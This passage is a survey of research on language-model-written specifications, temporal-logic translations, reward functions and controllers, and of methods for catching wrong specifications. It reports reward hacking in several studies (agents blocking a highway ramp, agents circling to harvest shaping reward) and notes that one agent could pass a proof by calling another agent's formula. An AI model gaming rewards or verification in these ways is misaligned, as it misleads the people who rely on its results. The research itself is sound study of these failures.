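The study compared its contracts with HoarePrompt, which uses no formal logic. HoarePrompt has a model describe in ordinary language what is true at each point in the program, then judge whether the program meets the problem description. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. The contracts accepted slightly fewer of the faulty programs but rejected three quarters of the correct ones, which would make them frustrating to use.

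These results all come from contest programs averaging 33 lines, whose descriptions are usually more detailed than industrial requirements. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode to keep the answers short, which may have reduced accuracy considerably.

### Specifications written from a description alone

The Verus-SpecGym benchmark, the source of the earlier binary-search example, gives the model no program for the problem, so the model has no faulty code to copy. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 contest problems. Each model worked as an agent with tools, documentation, verifier feedback on a few sample cases, and up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

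Agarwal and colleagues measured faithfulness by running the specification. They compiled each one into an ordinary function that answers yes or no, then fed it inputs and outputs whose correctness they already knew. Some came from the contest's official tests. Others came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions, and these supplied most of the cases that a specification ought to reject. A specification had to get every case right:

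| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the columns consists of specifications that are too loose. For GPT-5.3-Codex, about a quarter of the specifications that accepted all the valid cases also accepted at least one invalid case. One postcondition in the study accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem required pairs without one.

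Writing the specification was also harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that the same model could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. A model's skill at writing code is therefore weak evidence that its specifications are correct.

The best score here is three times the one for faulty C programs, but the two are hard to compare. The agents had tools and time, the verifiers differ, and a specification can pass a finite set of tests and still be unfaithful.

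Nair and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.6, and tried to apply every common measure at once to 350 tasks in Lean. Their measures fall into four groups:

- whether Lean accepts the specification as well formed
- how much it resembles a reference specification
- whether a tool can prove the two equivalent
- how it behaves on examples

On the first measure, the model scored between 85 and 96 per cent on the 189 tasks from one of the two source benchmarks, depending on how the researchers had set it up. The last measure was meant to show whether the specifications were right, but mostly it did not. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed the examples, 469 did not pass, and 102 produced no measurement. Errors in the testing software caused at least 357 of the 469 failures, so it is unknown how many of those specifications were bad. The best set-up had 95 recorded passes in 189 attempts, which could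 be far below the model's real rate.

Comparing a specification with a reference can mislead, because the reference may be wrong. One task asks for the area of a triangle from its base $a$ and height $h$. GPT-5.6's specification required the result to be $ah/2$ for non-negative inputs. The benchmark's reference applies its condition only when $a = 0$, apparently because of a misplaced bracket, so it requires nothing for any other base. As Nair and colleagues point out, a program that answered 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3 would satisfy the reference. Scoring by equivalence to this reference would mark the model's correct specification as a failure.

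### Lockheed Martin's control systems

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, tested SpecVerify on nine small control systems that Lockheed Martin had published as verification challenges, including a monitor for triple sensors, an autopilot's mode logic and an airspeed warning. The C code for each system was 41 to 251 lines long and came from models in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems.

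For each of 58 requirements, SpecVerify gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the requirement's text and the program's code. The model first wrote a readable, semi-formal version of the requirement using the program's variable names. It then turned this into assertions, which are statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. A verifier searched for an input that would make an assertion false. The model could also add its own variables, for instance to store an earlier state, which let it express requirements that ordinary temporal logic cannot.

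Wang and colleagues compared the results with properties that people had written for CoCoSim, NASA's verification tool for Simulink models. They judged 46 of the 58 (79.31 per cent) to be logically equivalent. People had written CoCoSim properties for only 54 of the requirements, so the rate among those that could be compared is about 85 per cent.

The paper's other headline figure, 46.5 per cent "verification accuracy", is the share of requirements (27 of 58) that the verifier finished checking. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the unfinished cases to the verifier's limits rather than to badly written properties. CoCoSim also finished 27. Thirteen of SpecVerify's 27 belong to the autopilot's mode logic, which the paper marks as training cases. SpecVerify finished 14 of the other 45.

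The most interesting fault was in the triple-sensor monitor, which must output the middle one of three readings. The program chose the reading closest to their average, which always works in exact arithmetic. The verifier found that it fails for readings of about $2\times10^{-10}$, 2 and $2\times10^{24}$. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and the third reading is so large that rounding makes the other two seem equally far from the average. The program then picks the smallest reading instead of 2. CoCoSim had missed the error because it calculated with exact fractions. The error matters even though a working sensor would not give a reading of $10^{24}$, because the program is meant to handle sensors that have failed.

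The model had seen the code when it wrote that property, but the property still required "the middle value", as the prose did. If the model had written "the reading nearest the average", which is how the code calculates it, the property would have repeated the program's mistake and the proof might well have succeeded.

People also made a mistake in one CoCoSim property. They connected part of the logic to a constant zero instead of a counter, so the check ignored inputs above 50. SpecVerify avoided this mistake because the language model matched requirements to variables itself.

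The model itself misread the requirements in several ways. In one case it swapped the assertions for two requirements, so that each assertion checked the other's requirement. In another, it followed the document's definition of a "miscompare" as any difference between the sensor signals, although the code and the other requirements used a narrower one, in which one signal disagrees with the other two. For the airspeed warning, the CoCoSim team had added an assumption that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero. The model did not include this assumption, which appears nowhere in the document. Leaving out such an assumption usually causes a false alarm at worst, and some engineers would prefer to see the omission flagged.

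Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from October 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since. Wang and colleagues also tested an OpenAI model of similar age, which produced usable properties for only 35 of the 58 requirements. Neither figure is a good guide to how a current model would perform.

### Newer tests on temporal logic

More recent work on control requirements mostly concerns translation into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from seven real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. People judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right on 83 per cent of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro on 81 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 on 75 per cent and the lowest-scoring model on 63 per cent. With only 15 requirements, the differences between the top models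 mean little.

The failures clustered in two short requirements. One allows a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 5 of 30 attempts got it right. A typical wrong answer, from GPT-5-mini, was

$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \land \lnot e \land \lnot h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". It states that whenever the automatic mode is selected ($a$) and neither special condition holds ($\lnot e$, $\lnot h$), the override is permitted ($p$) at the next step. Nothing in it forbids the override when a special condition does hold, which was the point of the requirement. A controller that always permitted the override would satisfy the formula. The turnstile specification in the first section had the same gap, a missing "only if", and there the authors were people. The other hard requirement let only the person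 who started a call talk while everyone else listened. Many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both.

The documents of a real control project are harder still to translate, because the meaning of a sentence depends on tables elsewhere. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, used 79 requirements from the software that turns a Chinese satellite towards the Sun after it loses its orientation. Experts translated 76 of them into LTL and judged that the other three had no checkable content. Prompted directly, GPT-4o got 27 of the 76 right. Ma and colleagues then built a dictionary that links the documents' phrases to program variables, and sentence templates that force the model to state modes, conditions and timing. GPT-4o got 67 right with both, 53 with only the templates, and 41 with only the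 dictionary. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer models may gain less from this help, but they would still need the tables.

Under one requirement in the set, the computer must switch immediately to the star tracker if the satellite navigation signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode. A published translation tool, used without the dictionary, omitted the 12.8 seconds and translated "immediately" as "eventually", so a controller would satisfy the formula however long it delayed the switch.

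Most benchmarks would miss an error in a threshold. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), work on translation into temporal logic has mostly treated conditions as bare symbols, without measured signals, physical units or thresholds. In such a test, a tank is either "full" or not, so a model could not confuse 90 per cent of its volume with 90 per cent of its height.

Developers are also making these translators small enough to run on the machine itself. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes a family of translators that run on a laptop or a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They match or beat language models of the same class at much lower cost. Each translator covers only the kinds of requirement and the signals that its designers chose for one control system. That restriction should prevent some of the stranger errors,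 but if a rover translates its operator's sentence and acts on it at once, people have little time to read the formula.

A dictionary also changes what a formula describes. One of the satellite's requirements applies when the rotation rate on every axis has stayed below 0.15 degrees a second for 44.8 seconds. Ma and colleagues' system replaces this condition with one on a single timer variable, which another part of the program maintains. This makes the property easy to check, and experts approved such mappings. But if the timer code is wrong, the property can hold while the satellite is still tumbling, because the formula relies on the timer instead of the rotation rates.

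## Experiments on objectives and controllers designed by language models

An objective ranks behaviour, unlike a temporal logic formula, which sorts it into allowed and forbidden. When a language model writes the objective, someone still has to judge the result, and the experiments differ mainly in where that judgement came from.

### Rewards that researchers made wrong on purpose

The standard study of wrong rewards is older than AI-written ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote faulty reward functions and trained agents on them by reinforcement learning. The agents steered cars in simulated traffic, dosed insulin for simulated patients, set restrictions in a simulated epidemic and played an Atari game. For each task the researchers also had a true reward, which they kept out of the training, so they could measure how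 far the two came apart. They sorted the faults into three types, which the water tank can illustrate:

| Fault | What goes wrong | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The right quantities, with the wrong relative importance | Valve wear costs so little that the optimiser wears the valve out |
| Wrong concept | A related quantity replaces the one people care about | Height of water instead of volume |
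| Wrong scope | The right quantity, measured over too small an area or time | Counting spills from this tank but not from the one it drains into |

In their best-known example, self-driving cars on a highway were meant to keep everyone's journey short, but the reward measured the wrong concept, average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 cars are on the highway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge, everyone slows to 25 metres a second, and the average journey over 3 km takes 120 seconds. If a self-driving car blocks the ramp, the 40 cars travel at 30 metres a second while the two stand still, so the average speed rises to 28.6. But if the two blocked cars wait half an hour, the average journey rises to 186 seconds.

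Pan and his co-authors then made the agents more capable, with larger networks, longer training, finer control or better observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the wrong reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt. Cars controlled by small networks let other cars merge, but above a certain network size the controlled cars began to block the ramp. The owner's gains reversed here as the optimiser improved, whereas in the 10 kW machine from the section on mathematical results they reversed as the same optimiser kept going. A reward that worked with one controller may therefore fail with a stronger one.

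### Rewards written by a language model

In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. They gave it a description of a task and the simulator's source code, with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a simulated robot on each. The system then gave GPT-4 the robots' task scores and a record of how each term of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 revised the best candidate. After five rounds, the system kept the best reward function. Across 29 tasks, the rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent, and one helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen.

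The benchmarks' designers supplied the task score, which might record whether a hand had turned an object to the right position. Because this score was separate from the reward GPT-4 wrote, GPT-4 could not improve its results by making the reward easy to earn. But the score also determined which reward was selected, so the search could not select for anything the score left out. Ma and colleagues showed this with a running humanoid robot that was scored on speed. When people instead described in words what they disliked about its gait, the robot ended up slower, but 15 of 20 viewers preferred the new gait.

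Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied how such rewards go wrong. Most of their tasks take place in small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment pays only at the goal. An agent that moves at random may never get there, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write these, trained agents on the result, and measured how often the agents completed the task:

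| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | After diagnosis and repair | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks the AI-written rewards did harm, and so did the human-written ones, if only slightly on LavaGap.

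One faulty reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as the environment's maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while completing about 5 per cent of its attempts. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was a misunderstanding of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action. This is closer to an ordinary bug, and it disappeared once the prompt fully described the environment.

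Which reward the model wrote affected the results far more than chance in training did. When the researchers trained agents on five DoorKey rewards with five random starts each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation. A bad reward therefore tends to fail however many times the agent is retrained.

### What a repair needs to know

The repair in the table's fourth column begins with a short trial run of 500 attempts. If the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but it completes fewer than a fifth of its attempts, the system warns the model that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. The model then revises the reward up to three times.

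The warning is less important than it first appears. When the researchers sent back only the numbers, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. When they also included a fixed list of common failures, without saying which had occurred, it recovered to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. They then put the full description of the environment and the list of failures into the first prompt, and compared a single attempt with the repair loop for three models:

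| Model | DoorKey: one attempt | DoorKey: repaired | KeyCorridor: one attempt | KeyCorridor: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from a better brief, which costs less than a repair loop.

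The diagnosis also depends on a success rate that the model did not write. The tasks for two simulated running robots have no moment of success, so the recorded rate was always zero while the reward was in the hundreds or thousands. The system warned of cheating in every round, and the model removed parts of the reward that had been working. On one of the robots, a hopper, the repaired reward scored 525, compared with 882 for training on the standard reward for the same total time. Replacing the faulty rule stopped the false warnings but produced no reliable gain.

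Without a success rate, people can compare behaviour directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person wrote and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

The method trains an agent on the current reward and records its behaviour alongside that of a reference controller, which can be an older one already in use. A judge picks the better of each pair, a small neural network learns the correction $g$ from these choices, and the cycle repeats. Many corrections would explain the same choices, so the method adds two soft constraints. Where the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, $g$ should stay near zero. Where it ranked the pair wrongly, $g$ should lower the score of the worse behaviour and leave the score of the better one unchanged. These constraints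 suit rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the usual fault, and the method relaxes them over time in case the fault is different.

On the highway, for example, the judge would compare a recording of the blocked ramp with one of ordinary driving. The correction would then penalise blocking and leave the rest of the speed reward unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan's benchmark. It matched or beat every alternative they tried and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula judged the recordings in these tests. It picks the better of two recordings more reliably the further apart their scores are, and is right 88 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 2. A human judge can only penalise what the recording shows. Someone watching highway footage that leaves out the ramp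 would prefer the version in which the ramp is blocked, and the correction would then reinforce the error.

### A certificate for the extracted numbers

Other systems go from a request in prose to a finished controller. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, present one called S2C. A language model extracts target numbers from the request, and a conventional solver looks for a controller that meets them. The main target is the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance. The solver returns the controller's constants together with a matrix that proves an upper bound on this factor, and anyone can check the proof. If the request includes a settling time $T_s$, the solver must also make every deviation shrink at a rate of at least

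$$\alpha = \frac{3.9}{T_s}$$

because a deviation that shrinks at this rate falls to about 2 per cent of its size after $T_s$ seconds.

The language model's instructions include fixed rules for translating some prose requirements into numbers. "Fast" means a settling time of 2 to 3 seconds, and "smooth" means an overshoot (how far the response swings past its target) of 5 to 10 per cent. But achievable speed depends on the plant, and the water tank's valve alone takes up to 2 seconds to close. A controller that met the "fast" target in its model of the tank would have a valid certificate but be useless on the real one.

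Li and colleagues describe one design in detail, for an unstable three-state plant. The user asked for four things and marked only the overshoot as high priority:

| | Request | First design | Sixth design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | below 10% (high priority) | 93.9% | 34.2% |
| Settling time | 16 s, give or take 2 s | 18.6 s | 15.9 s |
| Proven bound on amplification | below 20 | 14.64 | 18.00 |
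| Decay rate | above 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The certificate does not cover overshoot, because the solver's problem contains no limit on it. As a result, the design failed only the request that the user had stressed. S2C's simulations did measure the overshoot, and GPT-5, which handled revisions, correctly identified that this type of synthesis cannot limit it. It recommended accepting the design or switching to another method. A user who receives only the code and its certificate may not know about the failure.

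For a settling time of 16 seconds, the formula requires a decay rate of at least 0.244, but the first design in the table has a rate of only 0.21. The solver could not have returned that design if it had enforced the constraint as published, so the software apparently differs from the published mathematics.

Across 14 benchmark plants, S2C scored 100 per cent on two headline measures. The first counts any controller that stabilises the plant as a success. The second counts designs that met every enforced specification within six rounds, but those specifications do not include overshoot. The solver is the most trustworthy part of the system, but the errors arise before it runs. If the solver finds no solution, the model is instructed to relax the amplification limit by 20 to 30 per cent, and the final certificate applies to the relaxed limit. The proof also assumes an exactly known linear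 plant and an actuator without limits.

### A second model to check the first

*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Louvain, Oxford and Michigan, adds a check at that point. The task is to steer a vehicle to a target around rectangular obstacles. ChatGPT-4o turns a description of the site into code that specifies the boundaries, obstacles, start and target. A tool called Dionysos then divides the site into a grid, works out which cells each command could lead to, and builds a controller that provably reaches the target and avoids the obstacles on that map. If the site is 5 units deep and the model writes 8, the controller may drive the vehicle through the back wall, because the proof covers only the model's map.

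A second copy of ChatGPT-4o compares the code with the description and either approves it or explains the mismatch. The first copy gets two attempts, after which the system stops and passes the objection to the user. The test had 20 sites, each described in three ways:

| Method | Correct results out of 60 | Sites solved for at least one wording | Sites solved for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
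| Model plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Model writes the map, Dionysos plans | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| The same, with the checker | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The paper's headline success rate of 80 per cent refers to 16 of the 20 sites. A user who describes the site once would get a correct controller 65 per cent of the time, and only half the sites got a correct controller with every rewording. The checker added just five correct results, but it also stopped most of the wrong maps from reaching the planner, and refusing a wrong map is much better than giving a guarantee about it.

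Every error in the test came from the model misreading the prose, not from faulty syntax, so a compiler would have caught none of them. The researchers limited the exchange to two attempts because in longer ones the first copy sometimes got the checker to approve wrong code that looked valid. The success counts are based on the researchers' knowledge of the 20 sites, which neither copy could influence. The checker's approval is weaker evidence because both copies are the same model reading the same sentence.

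In a follow-up, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) let the user state requirements that the model translates into temporal logic. Fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into English, which the user must confirm before Dionysos builds a controller. This check matters because the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly translated only 69 per cent of 5,900 test sentences. These sentences came from random formulas and are more convoluted than most engineers' requirements. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. The wording of the test sentences was often at fault too. The researchers rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrases that other models had produced, which raised the average score by about ten points.

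### Eleven requirements and a stalled rolling mill

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write whole controllers for a simulated steel mill, then audited them against formal requirements. The mill rolls a hot slab thinner over as many as 25 passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini wrote the controllers as short Python programs and revised them after seeing detailed results from eight test jobs. The researchers wrote the audit requirements and the reward, which covers the steel's temperature and grain size as well as efficiency, so the model supplied only the controllers.

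Over 52 searches, the best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a hand-written one with three simple rules. But over 81 further jobs it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the simple controller. The reward penalises passes that exceed these limits but does not rule them out, and the audit covers only the controller's commands, not the resulting forces.

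Three of the eleven requirements concern safety. The controller must never roll the slab below its target thickness, exceed the mill's limit for one pass or request a negative reduction. The researchers used a theorem prover to show that all 174 audited controllers meet these three requirements. These proofs are weak evidence that a controller is good, because one that always requests zero reduction would also pass, like the welded turnstile in the first section. Any reduction that the simulator permits satisfies all three. The researchers checked most of the other requirements, such as removing more from a thicker slab, by running each controller on 207 inputs.

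The best controller passed its audit with no errors. The researchers then gave it 42 jobs outside the range of the search, and it failed to finish five. In one, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The simulator allows reductions in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest permitted was 3.4 mm. The controller's rule for the final pass applies only if the whole remainder fits within the permitted reduction, and the remainder was 15 millionths of a millimetre too large. Another rule requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the controller repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

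The safety proofs remained true because a slab that is never thinned cannot become too thin. Siboni and colleagues point out that the fault would have been exposed by one more requirement, that the controller request a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least that much remains and the mill can remove it. The simple hand-written controller finished 40 of the 42 jobs, three more than the best AI-written one. Running four AI-written controllers on each job in the simulator and keeping the best result finished 41 or 42 jobs, depending on which collection the four came from. This works because the simulator records whether the slab reached its target, which no requirement mentioned.

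The requirement about thicker slabs could have revealed the fault, but none of the 207 test inputs hit a case that would show it. With a target of 5 mm, for example, the best controller removes 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm from one of 7.05 mm, because the thicker slab again just misses the rule for the final pass. An early version of the audit tool reported a proof that the controller met this requirement, along with 62 others. The tool could not translate the line that chose the reduction, so it used a leftover value of zero, which never decreases as slabs get thicker. The researchers corrected the tool, and it now leaves this requirement to testing for all 174 controllers. They found a similar fault in the requirement to wait longer when the steel's grain is too fine. The tool had compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller, so it proved the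 requirement for all 174. After the correction, it could prove it for 98.

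## Tests of ways to catch a wrong specification

Checking the rolling-mill controllers more thoroughly against the same eleven requirements would not have caught the stalled slab, because the requirements themselves needed checking. Aviation certification separates these two tasks. The ARP4754 guideline covers whether the requirements for an aircraft's systems are correct and complete. DO-178C starts from the requirements handed to the software and covers whether the code meets them. Most of the experiments so far concern whether code meets its requirements, while the remedies below are for checking the requirements themselves.

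Three faults in the water tank help to compare these methods: the jammed float, the 90 per cent limit misread as height, and a specification that forbids overflow but does not require any water in the tank, so that a valve that never opens satisfies it.

### Writing more down

The obvious remedy is a fuller specification. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering write a small Python program with GPT-4o. One task was to suggest free meeting slots, the other to check whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Everyone working on a task got the same short, vague description. A third of the participants went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria.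 The rest filled in a longer one that also asked for invariants (what must hold in every valid run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

| Written before prompting | Average tests failed, out of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 93% | +23 points |
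| Short template | 19.7 | 85% | +6 points |
| Long template | 11.4 | 31% | −22 points |

The short template cut failures by 8.7 per cent and the long one by 47.2 per cent. The groups differ clearly in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusts for the task, the long template's effect is about the same size and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The last column may matter more for safety. People who wrote nothing expected to pass about 57 per cent of the tests and passed 35, while those who filled in the long template expected about 43 per cent and passed 66. After listing what could go wrong, the template group trusted the code less, although it was much better.

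Only one of the 24 people with the long template passed every test. Some hidden tests checked plausible rules that the description did not state, so a participant who made a different but sensible choice would fail them. Participants also left part of their own specification out of their prompts. Those with the long template included about 60 per cent of the items, and those with the short one 45 per cent.

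A heading such as "behaviour the system must not exhibit" prompts people to write down what they already know. Someone might well add that the tank must fill. An engineer who has seen a jammed float would mention it, but other people probably wouldn't. An engineer who thinks the 90 per cent limit refers to height would write the wrong limit in more places.

### Asking about examples

A template leaves the author to think of the open questions. Lahiri (2026) proposes in *Intent Formalization* that software should help find them. Intent formalization means translating what a user informally wants into something a machine can check, such as a single test, a contract or a complete formal specification. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4 if every number that appears more than once should be removed.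 Only the user can decide which is right, so each question to the user should resolve as much ambiguity as possible.

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to write several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. It shows the user the top-ranked test, asks whether the program should behave that way, and discards the programs whose behavior doesn't match the answer. Tests that about half the programs pass rank highest, because either answer then eliminates many candidates.

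Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked 15 people to say which of five AI-written programs, if any, was correct for each of three tasks. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, though nine came from academia. They were right 40 per cent of the time without help and 84 per cent of the time after answering yes or no to two tests. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were right 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than with no help.

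One task shows why supplying the answer is harder than judging a proposed one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer makes the system discard every correct program.

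The researchers had chosen tests that separated the five programs. In practice the programs may not differ, because a model often repeats the same reading of a specification. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed information from a set of programming tasks and found that a model's samples agreed but were wrong on 23 to 55 per cent of them, depending on the model and on what was missing, compared with about 10 per cent for the original descriptions. If every sample takes 90 per cent as height, TiCoder has no disagreement on which to base a question.

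*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gets around this by constructing the disagreement. A model first lists the points that the requirement leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only on that point, and the system looks for an input on which they give different results. The user picks a result, and the system keeps the input and the answer as a permanent test. For the tank, the open point would be whether "90 per cent" refers to height or volume, and a suitable input would be water at 87 per cent of the height, where a program that goes by height keeps the valve open and one that goes by volume shuts it.

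Mitsui tested the method on 40 small tasks, each with one planted open question. With each of two models, the method found an input that distinguished the two interpretations for 92.5 per cent of the questions. Of 600 test suites that models had written in the ordinary way, 42.7 per cent contained no test that could do so. The user has to sort through extra questions, though. When a model listed the open points in a requirement, it included the planted one in all 30 trials, but it typically listed seven points, and only about a sixth of all the points listed concerned the planted one. The method would catch the jammed float only if the model's list included what to do when the sensor reading is wrong.

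A model can get correct answers about what a developer wants and still write the wrong formal specification. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) let a model ask up to ten questions before another model wrote a formal specification in Lean. A second copy of the questioning model played the developer and could see the correct specification. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and GPT-5.6 wrote the specification, the share of correct specifications rose by 6.3 percentage points to 65.6 per cent. When Sonnet did both, the share fell. Real developers, who don't have the correct specification, would presumably help less.

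### Several versions of the program

Redundancy is routine in hardware, and engineers have tried it in software since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected both programs if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The Swedish railways used the method for signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

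*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

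In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. These failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Mixing suppliers did not remove the problem. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

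Both experiments judged the programs against a fixed reference, so they provide much evidence about implementation errors and very little about specification errors. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tockey (2026) interprets a later analysis of the same faults differently and attributes them to boundary cases that the specification did not cover. The 2026 study did find one real ambiguity in the specification, about which of two equivalent angles to compare when the comparison allows for rounding. The reference program used one, so programs that used the other were counted as wrong.

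Disagreement between versions is useful because it can point to such gaps. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, used AI to write five versions of a drawing program from one 23,000-line specification. When a user dragged a colour's saturation to zero and back, two versions lost the hue and turned green into red, while two others kept it. The specification had not covered this case, so Hickey added a rule. By Hickey's account, most gaps showed up as soon as there was a second version to compare with the first. This was one developer's project and did not involve machinery, but the method would carry over to a controller.

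Agreement among programs is much less informative than disagreement. Each of Hickey's five programs read the specification file at startup and built its controls from that file, so a wrong number there would have appeared in all of them. Likewise, if five programs were written from the tank's two-line specification, a jammed float would cause the same error in all five, and they would still agree.

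Duplicating the specification makes more sense. Knight and Leveson describe an early project in which engineers independently wrote two formal specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote code. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so they were independent only in syntax. With language models, duplicating a specification takes little work. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated requirements for medical devices into logic several times, and a solver checked whether the versions meant the same thing. Mitsui reports that 12 of 64 requirements produced versions with different meanings.

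The comparison only works, though, if the program doesn't reuse the formula it is checked against. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent formalises a set of eligibility rules and another writes a program from the same text. The second agent can pass the proof by having its program call the first agent's formula, so the researchers search for such calls and exclude those cases. The circular-wait program passed without cheating.

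### Testing the specification itself

Another check is to plant a bug in a correct program and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may be too weak to rule out the bug. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this check for Dafny, a language that combines programs with their specifications. In one example, a program returns the elements common to two lists. If the step that collects them is deleted, the program always returns an empty list, but the proof still succeeds because the specification requires only that every returned element be in both lists. Lahiri describes the same flaw in a specification by GPT-4 that expert reviewers had labelled strong.

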